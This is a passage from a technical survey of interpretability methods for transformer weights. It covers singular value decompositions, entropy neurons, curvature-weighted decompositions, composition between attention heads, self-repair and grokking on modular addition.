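None of these steps removes the division itself. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from treating this division as a fixed scaling in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They calculated each attention head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token in GPT-2 small in two ways. The usual shortcut keeps the normalization's scale fixed. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final stream vector and normalizes again. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the average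 exact contribution.

The formula σ(v·a)(u·e) for a singular term's contribution uses the same shortcut when researchers apply it with a fixed scale. For a small piece, the contribution and the error from ignoring the change in scale both shrink in proportion to the piece's size, so the approximation isn't safe just because a singular term is usually much smaller than a whole head.

### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

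Because of the division in layer normalization, a network can use directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues studied a group of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that have large output weights but barely change any token's score relative to the others. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

In an SVD of the unembedding, the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th of 768, and the neurons write almost entirely along the directions beyond that point. This lengthens the stream vector without directly changing the scores. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores together. For example, if three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 87%. Doubling the divisor halves the scores and lowers that probability to 67% without changing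 the order of the tokens.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with LayerNorm's scale free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements barely differed. For six of the unusual neurons, which they call entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect. (Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.) About 80% of these neurons' effect passed through the scale in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

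One neuron in GPT-2 slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next word. Keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its normal level in such text reduced entropy by up to 70% for artificial repeats and up to 20% for natural ones.

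Miyashita's audit read the first 30 directions of each unembedding. The same procedure would miss the very weak directions that GPT-2's entropy neurons use. Reading all 768 directions would not help, because sorting the vocabulary along them would not reveal the neurons' main effect, which does not depend on which tokens rank highest.

Later work supports this account of the neurons but suggests that GPT-2 usually doesn't need them. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing its changing scale with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The entropy neurons became inactive in the resulting models, as Stolfo and colleagues' explanation predicts, but the loss on filtered text was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's.

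The average loss on filtered text may understate the effect of normalization in unusual cases. On the unfiltered dataset, the largest GPT-2 had an average loss of 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median hardly changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the difference to a few sequences on which the model without LayerNorm was extremely overconfident. Inactive entropy neurons and unfamiliar tokens are both possible causes, since the filter had removed sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

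The nearly unused directions may also depend on the model's training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. The version with dropout generally had smaller singular values in its unembedding, especially among the ten or so smallest. The researchers suggest that dropout may encourage entropy neurons to form by making more of these directions available.

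Cancedda's work from the same year gives another reason not to dismiss the weakest unembedding directions, because it linked them to attention sinks. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes the sinks as catching a sequence of tokens and tagging them with a common direction. Such a tag could be useful to later layers without changing any token's score, so directions with little effect on the unembedding's output would suit it. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses Cancedda's technique of removing selected singular directions from a vector. It applies the technique to language models that turn whole passages into vectors, to find a part of the unembedding's spectrum that it calls the edge spectrum.

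### Weighting a matrix by its inputs

If W = diag(10, 1) receives uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variances of 0.0001 and 4, the output variances are 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 and 1² × 4 = 4. The second direction therefore has 400 times as much output variance as the first, although the singular values alone would make the first look ten times as important.

A covariance-weighted SVD corrects the ranking by decomposing WC^½ instead of W. C is the activation covariance, and C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. In the example, C^½ is diag(0.01, 2), so WC^½ is diag(0.1, 2), and the second direction ranks first.

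The method follows from the earlier formula for output error, the squared size of (W − W′)C^½ when C measures average squared inputs. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k strongest terms of WC^½ and multiplying the result by C^−½ gives the rank-k matrix whose outputs are closest to those of W on the data. The new write directions are the principal components of the layer's outputs, the perpendicular directions along which those outputs vary most. The new read vectors are usually not perpendicular, but the amounts they read are uncorrelated across the data.

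A direction's rank depends on whether C measures squared activations or variation around the mean. The "herself" direction in GPT-2's layer 11 writes a large amount on both "he" and "she" prompts, so it would rank highly by squared activations. It could rank much lower by variation around the mean, because the two amounts are almost the same.

Weighting by the covariance does not solve the problem of overlapping directions. The engineer's 2×2 matrix did one job for each input, but its SVD returned a sum and a difference. If the inputs are active one at a time, equally often and with the same strength, the matrix of their average squares and products is a multiple of the identity, so the weighted SVD has the same directions as the ordinary one. Its write directions must still be perpendicular, so it cannot return (3, 4) and (0, 5).

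Weighting directions by their average squared input can also rank a rare feature very low. A feature that has strength 10 on one token in 10,000 adds 0.01 to that average, while a feature that is always present at strength 0.2 adds 0.04. If the matrix scales both equally, the constant feature will rank higher, however important the rare one is when it appears.

Manvi and Tajreen compared singular vectors in Gemma with random directions and individual columns, but not with a covariance-weighted SVD, which would be a useful benchmark. At layer 12, whole-matrix singular vectors each captured an average of 1.5% of the MLP output, compared with 12.2% for directions from separate blocks, which can overlap. The same number of directions from a covariance-weighted SVD would capture the largest possible share of the total squared output for a set of that size. If the ordinary singular vectors captured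 far less, that would be good evidence that ignoring the inputs had produced the wrong directions.

### Small singular values in trained models

The diagonal example was made up, so it doesn't show whether trained models put important inputs along their weak directions. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that some do. They calculated each read direction's largest cosine with any eigenvector of the activation covariance. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for directions at both ends of the spectrum, where the singular values fell outside the range for a random matrix. It was considerably lower in between. A random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space would typically reach a little over 0.1.

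When a read direction is exactly an eigenvector of the covariance, weighting changes the strength of its term but not its directions. A cosine of 0.5 is well above chance, but it is an angle of 60°, so weighting could turn many of these directions considerably. A match with an eigenvector also doesn't identify a feature, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another and can mix several features.

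Staats and colleagues then tested whether the weak directions affect predictions. They ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M by size, split them into ten equal groups, and removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest values did substantial damage. For both types of MLP matrix, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum.

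This pattern depends on the type of matrix and the model. The attention output matrices mostly stayed within the random range and showed little alignment with the activations. In Llama-8B, the small singular values of the MLP output matrix showed little alignment either. Staats and colleagues suspect that Llama's gating makes some of those weights redundant.

The shape of a matrix helps explain how a small singular value can be informative. A random square matrix has many singular values close to zero. In a tall matrix like GPT-2 medium's W_in, nearly all of them start well above zero, so training can lower them as well as raise them. A value below the random range could mean that the matrix has learned to damp a direction in which its inputs vary a lot, and what remains after damping may still be a large part of the output. During Pythia's training, the directions with large singular values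 aligned with the activations within the first 1,000 updates, and those with the smallest values aligned only in the later stages.

An early version of the paper went further and claimed that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. But in the first case, fine-tuning could have repaired the damage, so the comparison doesn't show that those directions were unimportant beforehand. The early version also warned that pruning small values might undo a model's alignment, but a question-answering test can't establish this. The abstract of *Small Singular Values Matter*, as published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, makes the more measured claim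 that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Covariance weighting does not account for what later layers do with a matrix's output. A term can write a large amount along a direction that no later layer uses. Gradients supply some of the missing information, because they measure how much a small change in each output would change the loss.

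K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, combines both sides. If G is the covariance of the gradients at a matrix's outputs, K-FAC estimates that changing the weights by ΔW raises the loss of a trained model by

½ ‖G^½ ΔW C^½‖².

An SVD of G^½WC^½ therefore ranks terms by their predicted effect on the loss. *LSVD* (2026) uses this kind of decomposition to compress models that process images and text. It estimates that removing a component raises the loss by half the square of that component's singular value.

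The ranking in the diagonal example can change again. Suppose that the gradient variance is 100 for the first output and 0.0001 for the second, because later layers barely use the second:

| Matrix decomposed | Strength of first direction | Strength of second direction |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1 |
| WC^½ | 0.1 | 2 |
| G^½WC^½ | 1 | 0.02 |

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) used K-FAC to look for the weights that a model relies on to recite memorized text. Each of their components pairs an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of C, instead of coming from an SVD of the weight matrix W. W determines only the coefficient of uvᵀ, which is uᵀWv. They rank the pairs by the product of the two eigenvalues, which estimates the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises, on average over the data, when the weights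 move along uvᵀ.

They expected memorization to depend on low-curvature components. The loss on a single memorized passage may be very sensitive to particular directions in weight space, but each passage depends on different directions, so the curvature along any one of them is small when averaged over many texts. Mechanisms that many texts share should have more consistent curvature.

To compare this approach with the SVD, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly memorized and ordinary texts activate different parts of each spectrum. At the input to the layer-22 MLP of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, ordinary text activated the top 10% of K-FAC's input directions 26% more strongly than memorized text did. Memorized text activated the bottom half 23% more strongly, and the groups in between fell in order. The SVD's read directions also separated the two kinds of text in a few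 places, but without a consistent order. In the last layer, memorized text activated the top 10% of them more strongly. In an image classifier that the researchers had trained to memorize some wrong labels, K-FAC separated memorized from ordinary images in the last layer, but the SVD did not.

Part of K-FAC's advantage may be built into this comparison. Its input directions are the principal components of activations on general training text, so ordinary text should be prominent along the top ones regardless of the weights. The researchers' editing experiment is better evidence because it changes the weights. When they kept only the components with the most curvature, the model recited much less memorized text. On passages that neither method had targeted, the edit suppressed recitation far better than a method trained to remove particular passages, and it did less harm to the model's predictions.

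The edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, though the model could still reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. Components with little curvature are therefore not dispensable. Curvature is averaged over the data, so a direction that matters for only a few facts contributes very little to it, much as a rare feature contributes little to the activation covariance.

K-FAC also relies on two simplifying assumptions, which *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) sets out. One is that a layer's input activations are independent of the gradients at its outputs. Suppose an input and an output's gradient are each 1 on half the data and 0 on the rest. K-FAC multiplies their average squares and gets a curvature of 0.25. The correct value is 0.5 if they are always 1 on the same data and 0 if they never are. *LSVD* derives a number for each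 layer that shows whether K-FAC tends to overestimate or underestimate its curvature, but this number is an average, so it cannot correct the error for each component.

The other assumption is that weight gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. K-FAC therefore predicts the effect of editing two layers by adding the predicted effects of editing each alone. This would underestimate the effect of removing two mechanisms in different layers that back each other up, since removing either one may barely change the loss while removing both raises it a lot.

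## Computations that run through several heads and layers

A head's write direction affects a prediction only if a later layer or the unembedding reads it. Elhage and colleagues found an example in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. One head in the first layer attends mostly to the previous token, so in the text "green tea … green" it adds information about "green" at the position of "tea". Some heads in the second layer, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. At the second "green", they attend to "tea" and make it more likely as the next word. Someone who studied only the first-layer head would learn that it copies the previous token, but not that the copy affects where later heads attend.

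### Measuring whether one head reads another

Let M be the OV matrix of an earlier head and Q the QK matrix of a later one. When the earlier head attends to a vector x, it adds a multiple of Mx to the stream. The later head computes the score rᵀQs, where r is the vector at the current position and s the vector at another position, and it can use Mx in three ways:

| Kind of composition | What the earlier head changes | Product of matrices |
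|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for | MᵀQ |
| Key | Which positions match | QM |
| Value | What the later head copies | M₂M, where M₂ is its own OV matrix |

Elhage and colleagues measure key composition with the score ‖QM‖ / (‖Q‖ ‖M‖), where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Query and value composition have scores of the same form. A high score means the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to.

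The product can have a different strongest direction from either factor:

```
     | 10  0  0 |        | 0  0  0 |         | 0  0  0 |
M =  |  0  2  0 |   Q =  | 0  1  0 |   QM =  | 0  2  0 |
     |  0  0  0 |        | 0  0  8 |         | 0  0  0 |
```

The two heads communicate only along the second axis, which ranks second in both M and Q. M writes most strongly along the first axis, which Q does not read, and Q reads most strongly along the third, where M writes nothing. An analyst who labelled only the top singular vector of each matrix would miss the connection.

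A product can also have a singular direction that neither factor has. If M is diag(2, 1) and Q reads only along (0.71, 0.71), the product reads from the earlier head's input along (0.89, 0.45), a blend of M's two read directions.

### Splitting the score by singular direction

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested these scores on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had traced which heads work together in the indirect-object task. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) detects that "John" is repeated. Four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use this information to keep the mover head 9.9 from attending to "John", so 9.9 copies "Mary".

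Ordinary composition scores were not reliably higher for heads known to work together than for random pairs. The researchers therefore split the earlier head's OV matrix into singular terms and calculated a score for each term.

This could help because a whole head's score averages over its terms, and a single strong connection can disappear in that average. For one term σuvᵀ, the query-composition score is ‖Qᵀu‖ / ‖Q‖. The strength σ cancels, so the score measures only how strongly the later head reads along u. The square of the whole head's score is the average of its terms' squared scores, weighted by σ². A random direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically scores about 0.036. If a head has 64 equally strong terms, of which one scores 0.36 and the others 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.058.

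When the researchers split the scores into terms, one term stood out in each inhibition head. In head 8.6, the third-strongest term scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. Head 3.0 had two such terms, its second- and third-strongest, which fed into the inhibition heads. On sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

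This is good evidence for the SVD as a way to divide these heads. The squared scores add up to the same total for any 64 perpendicular directions that span the space a head writes to. If the mover head read an equal blend of four singular directions, each would score about half as much as the blend. A single outlier means that the SVD of the earlier head isolated a direction that the later head reads, even though it was computed without reference to the later head.

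The result for head 3.0 is less tidy because its two outlying terms both feed into the seventh-strongest singular term of head 7.9. That term has only one read direction, so head 3.0's two write directions affect it only through a single combination. The SVD has therefore split one rank-one pathway into two pieces, and multiplying the two heads' matrices would rejoin them.

Splitting the score also makes it depend on the choice of singular vectors, unlike the score for a whole matrix. That choice is partly arbitrary when strengths are equal, and *Formalizing composition*, an online post about such measures, argues that they should not depend on it.

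The method found no outlying terms for key composition between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. An induction head has to match whatever token came before, so the signal probably needs many directions. A search for a single outlying direction would miss such a connection even if it were important.

### Testing the channels

The researchers then removed the outlying terms and measured how much more attention the mover head paid to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing one term from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though head 7.3 made little difference. They also did the reverse and kept only one term in each inhibition head:

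| Terms kept in each inhibition head | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | 0.3 |
| The one with the highest singular value | 0.04 |

Four well-chosen terms preserve almost half of the effect, while the strongest terms preserve almost none, so strength was a poor guide to importance here too.

To test what the signal represents, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of its second-strongest write direction. Negative multiples made the mover head attend less to whichever name came first, and positive multiples made it attend less to the second. The effect was the same whichever name was correct, so the direction represents a name's position in the text rather than the name itself. Directions from random heads and other singular terms did not have this effect. A list of tokens would probably not reveal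 this function.

Attention is only an intermediate step, and earlier work by Makelov and colleagues had warned that changes along a chosen direction can be misleading about how a model normally works. The researchers therefore swapped the signals in the inhibition channel between pairs of prompts that differed only slightly. On average, this removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores, and it changed the answer in 35% of cases. The singular directions had not been optimized for this purpose, but they came close to a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimized, which removed 111.5% of the gap and changed 45.1% of answers.

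### Finding the missing item in a list

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick next asked whether the same channel could explain a failure on a different task. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. GPT-2's accuracy falls as the list gets longer, and the model tends to name the last object whether or not it is correct.

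The inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects in these prompts. Changing a single term could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three terms together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and ran the whole dataset at each point on a three-dimensional grid. Different regions of the grid moved the mover head's attention to different places in the list. As the researchers added objects to the list, the regions for the middle objects became narrower, and these regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

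They then set the three terms to values from the correct object's region. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the original model's accuracy with four objects.

This intervention uses the position of the correct answer, so it does not give GPT-2 a way to solve the task on its own. But it confirms that the directions control which item the model retrieves, and it shows that a mechanism found in a task with two names also applies to longer lists. The crowding of the regions is weaker evidence about why the model fails on long lists, because other parts of the task also get harder. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also lose accuracy as lists grow, but more slowly. The paper does not establish whether those models use the same mechanism.

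### A new connection with an uncertain purpose

In the indirect-object task, the researchers already knew which heads to examine. To see whether they could find something new from the weights, they searched every head before layer 9 for terms that the mover head reads. The strongest term of head 8.3, which earlier studies of the task had not identified, scored highest.

The researchers needed data to work out what this term does. Head 8.3 attends to earlier words that could plausibly come next. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% when the verb doesn't fit the noun. Removing the head's strongest term changed the attention difference in the indirect-object task by less than 0.01, so 8.3 does not appear to be another inhibition head. When the researchers added a large multiple of that term's write direction to the stream,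 the mover head's attention to the token that 8.3 had chosen rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

The composition score thus found a promising connection but not what the connection does, and the researchers say they cannot yet identify function directly from weights. They also found a single dominant inhibition term in Pythia-160M, and adding it to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition. But their query and key scores do not apply directly to models with rotary position encoding, because those models have no single QK matrix for each head.

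### Computations shared among heads

*Talking Heads* examines one earlier head at a time, so it could miss something that several heads compute together but none computes alone, a possibility that researchers call attention-head superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported a toy example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain patterns were unusually common. For example, if 0 had appeared earlier, 4 followed 1 and 5 followed 2 unusually often. One head cannot learn both rules by attending to 0, because its output would be the same in both cases. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the networks spread each rule over at least two heads.

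Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) how two heads can learn many such rules:

| Text | Head A | Head B | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | Attends to 1 and raises the score of 4 | Attends to 0 and does nothing | Predicts 4 |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | Attends to 1 and raises the score of 4 | Attends to 1 and lowers the score of 4 | No prediction |

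On the tokens 1 and 2, the OV matrices of heads A and B are negatives of each other, so they have the same singular values and the same singular vectors, apart from a sign. Read separately, the token lists for head A would suggest that 4 always follows 1, and those for head B would suggest that it never does. Neither OV matrix contains the condition that 0 must have appeared, because that condition is in head B's QK matrix.

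After working out this algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the right name for it. The discussion of the online post *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* includes a broader version of this criticism: a computation that looks spread out may be one the analyst does not understand yet, and it need not involve packing more circuits into a model than would otherwise fit.

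A second toy model fits the idea better. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly compressed five heads with random, sparse OV matrices into two heads. The original five formed a geometric pattern much like that of features in superposition. But the matrices had to be sparse, and the researchers supplied the attention patterns, so the model did not have to learn where to attend.

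*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence from a larger network. The team trained a stand-in for individual attention layers of an 18-layer transformer. It had 100,000 features, each able to move information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Restricting each feature to one head made the features harder to interpret, and the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

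Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They take this as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers, though they present all their results as preliminary.

Duplication could explain part of both results. If layers 4 and 10 carry the same information, separate autoencoders have to encode it twice, even if each layer works well alone. A feature might also do better with several heads because those heads do similar jobs. To show that heads jointly compute something, researchers would need to remove them separately and together, then check that the remaining heads cannot do the job.

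In another experiment that bears directly on the singular terms of QK matrices, they tried to reproduce attention patterns with pairs of query and key features, where each pair adds a rank-one term to the score. They struggled to match the original patterns with a small number of active pairs, and almost all of the success they had came from around a thousand induction features. They suspect that many attention features have higher rank. Franco and colleagues, however, found that a few singular terms often account for a head's attention to a particular token. The two findings are compatible because explaining why a head attends to one token on a narrow task is easier than reproducing the head's behaviour on all text.

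### Early layers can change what a token looks like

A researcher who turns a later head's read directions into token lists usually multiplies them by the embedding matrix. This assumes that the vector for a word still resembles its embedding when the head reads it. Suppose the embeddings of "love" and "war" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head reads along (0.6, 0.8). The list would put "war" first, with a score of 0.8 against 0.6. But if an early MLP has changed the vector for "love" to (0.3, 1.0) and the vector for "war" to (1.0, 0.1), the head responds more to "love", with 0.98 against 0.68.

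*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) deals with this by passing each token's embedding through GPT-2 small's first MLP and using the output as the token's effective embedding when studying head 10.7. After "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

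The head therefore has to match two different vectors for one word. On the query side, the vector for "love" represents the model's prediction that the word comes next, so the researchers used its unembedding vector. On the key side, the vector represents the word's presence in the text, so they used its effective embedding. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head gave a predicted token on the query side its highest score with the same token on the key side.

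GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might have given the same result. To check this, the researchers put effective embeddings on both sides, and the match was much weaker. A token list that used the same vectors for both sides of this QK matrix would hide the difference between a word that is present and a word the model is predicting.

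They analyzed the OV matrix in the same way. For 84.70% of tokens, when the head attended to the token, that token's own score was among the ten that fell most. They then tested the whole explanation on web text by removing everything the head did except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

McDougall and colleagues did all of this without the SVD. They multiplied the head's matrices by the embeddings and unembeddings and looked for a pattern across the whole vocabulary. A rule that matches every token with itself resembles an identity matrix, whose singular directions are arbitrary, so individual singular terms might have shown much less than the complete product did.

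Effective embeddings are limited too, because they describe one token in isolation, while the vector that reaches layer 10 also contains information from other positions and from the layers in between. McDougall and colleagues found that their idealized queries and keys did not fully represent the head's behaviour. When they kept only the parts of real queries that lie along unembedding vectors, they recovered less of the head's effect.

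### When other components compensate

Deleting one singular term had little overall effect, which Millidge and Black attributed to other heads and layers doing similar work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensates for some of the missing output. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious cause of such backups.

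Copy suppression is one reason other heads compensate when some are removed. Suppose that mover heads add 5 to a name's score and suppression heads subtract 2 in response, for a net effect of 3. If a researcher removes the mover heads, the suppression heads have nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. In the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for three missing mover heads to two suppression heads. Other heads acted as backups, doing little until the mover heads were removed.

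Normalization can also compensate for the removal of a head, even if no other head changes its output. Suppose the final stream has components of 4 along "fire", 4 along a second direction and 3 along a third, all perpendicular. Its length is 6.40, so the "fire" component is 0.62 after scaling to length one. If we remove a head that supplied 1 of the "fire" component and all 3 of the third, the stream's length falls to 5. The scaled "fire" component is then 0.60, whereas dividing by the old length would have given 0.47.

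*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that this happens in real models. In Pythia-160M, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm can compensate when a head in the last layer is removed. The paper found compensation there and traced it to the change in scale.

A researcher can separate these effects by removing a singular term twice, once with all later components held at their original values and once with them free to respond. If the first removal has a large effect and the second a small one, the term contributed to the original prediction, but later components compensate for its removal. To test for backup copies in earlier or parallel heads, the researcher also needs to remove several suspected copies together.

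### Why multiplying along a path is not enough

Since products of matrices can reveal connections that separate matrices hide, it might seem natural to multiply the matrices along every path through a network. Elhage and colleagues call a chain of heads linked by value composition a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the number of possible chains grows quickly:

| Heads in the chain | Number of chains |
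|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 4 | 10,264,320 |

Chains of every length, plus the direct path that skips all the heads, total about 23 trillion paths. Query and key composition add many more. Most of these paths may not matter. When Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in their two-layer model and removed the contribution of all the two-head chains together, the loss changed little. They expect such chains to matter more in larger models.

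Splitting each head into singular terms makes the search larger. Every pair of heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of terms, or about 39 million pairs across the model for each kind of composition. Among that many pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.2, more than five times the typical size. Some large overlaps will therefore occur by chance, and superposition produces other spurious connections in real weights.

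A large product also shows only a potential connection between two heads. The chain contributes only when both heads attend to the relevant tokens, so M₂M can have a strong singular direction that the model never uses on ordinary text.

MLPs are a more basic obstacle, because no fixed matrix describes how a signal passes through them. When one head writes to the residual stream and a later head reads from it, the product of their matrices describes the direct connection, apart from normalization. But the signal can also travel through the MLPs in between. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b come from two different heads. It outputs 0.5 when both heads supply 1, but 0 when only one does. Adding up the effects of separate paths would therefore suggest that neither head influences the neuron.

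Normalization also lies between the factors, so the same path can contribute different amounts at different positions. Parameter decomposition searches for pieces of the weights that matter together instead of listing paths, but it has to run the network on data to find them.

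## Networks whose mechanism is known independently

Nobody knows the full mechanism of GPT-2, so researchers who find a meaningful-looking singular vector there have nothing to check it against. Some simpler networks allow a check, because theorists have solved the training equations of deep linear networks and researchers have worked out the algorithm a small transformer uses to add numbers. Bilinear layers allow another kind of check, because a set of symmetric matrices describes their computation exactly.

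### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network applies several matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is more complicated because the update to each matrix depends on the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a network with two matrices, y = BAx, trained by gradient descent on squared error.

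Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are whitened, meaning that the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples is the identity matrix. The input–output correlation matrix, which is the sum of yxᵀ, then contains everything the network can learn. Its SVD is a sum of terms suvᵀ, which they call modes.

They also assumed that the starting weights are already aligned. The read directions of A are the v's, the write directions of B are the u's, and each write direction of A is a read direction of B. From such a start, the matrices stay aligned and the modes do not affect one another. If m is a mode's strength in the product BA, it grows according to

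τ dm/dt = 2m(s − m),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, because a weak connection in one layer gives the other layer little reason to change. It is fastest at m = s/2 and stops when m reaches s. If the mode starts at strength m₀, the solution is

m(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀).

With τ = 1, a starting strength of 0.001, and two modes with s = 4 and s = 1, the stronger mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 1.04, when the weaker one is still below 1% of its final strength. The weaker mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 3.45. The network therefore learns the modes as separate units, strongest first. After training, an SVD of A alone would give the right read directions, and an SVD of B alone would give the right write directions.

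These units need not match a person's description of the task. Suppose the training set contains only the engineer's two jobs from the earlier 2×2 example, (1, 0) → (3, 4) and (0, 1) → (0, 5). These inputs are whitened, and the input–output correlation is the engineer's matrix. The network learns the sum term about three times as fast as the difference term, because their strengths are √45 and √5. Partway through training, the network outputs roughly (1.5, 4.5) for both inputs. The SVD correctly describes how this network learns, but neither term is one of the two jobs.

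The assumption about starting weights matters least. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, the modes closely followed the predicted curves. They also found an approximate match in a network with tanh activation functions, trained on data with 32 perpendicular inputs and a tree-like structure, but they warn that this match probably depends on the problem.

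A transformer violates the assumption of linearity because of its softmax, activation functions and normalization. Its inputs are not whitened either. Suppose a linear network must learn diag(3, 1), and its inputs have average squares of 0.1 and 10 along the two axes. The input–output correlations are then 0.3 and 10, so the network learns the second direction first. The finished matrix still ranks the first direction higher, so its singular values no longer show which direction mattered more during training.

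### A transformer that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. The model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons but no normalization. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorized them quickly. It learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

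The researchers found that the model treats numbers as angles, as on a clock face. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The model then works in three steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these waves and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

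The score is highest when c is the correct answer. The model computes this score for each of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results, which makes the correct answer stand out more.

Much of the evidence comes from the matrix that maps neurons to output scores, the product of the unembedding and W_out. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. The model's loss fell by half when Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neuron activations along these directions, and became worse than that of uniform guessing when they removed that part. A sharp drop after the tenth singular value would therefore correctly show how many dimensions the output computation uses.

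### Why the SVD can miss the circles

The individual singular vectors are less informative, because the two waves at each frequency have nearly equal strength. Suppose the score were α cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + β sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). At the correct answer, this equals α cos²(wc) + β sin²(wc). With α = 2 and β = 1, it would range from 1 to 2 depending on the correct answer. Nothing in the task favours some answers over others, so training should make α and β about equal.

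Nanda and colleagues measured nearly equal coefficients for the two waves at each frequency. Both are 44.1 for frequency 14, and they are 66.6 and 67.8 for frequency 42. These coefficients are not singular values, because they combine the weights with the neuron activations. But the two waves are perpendicular and equally long across the 113 answers, so if the neurons treat them alike, the matrix has two nearly equal singular values for each frequency.

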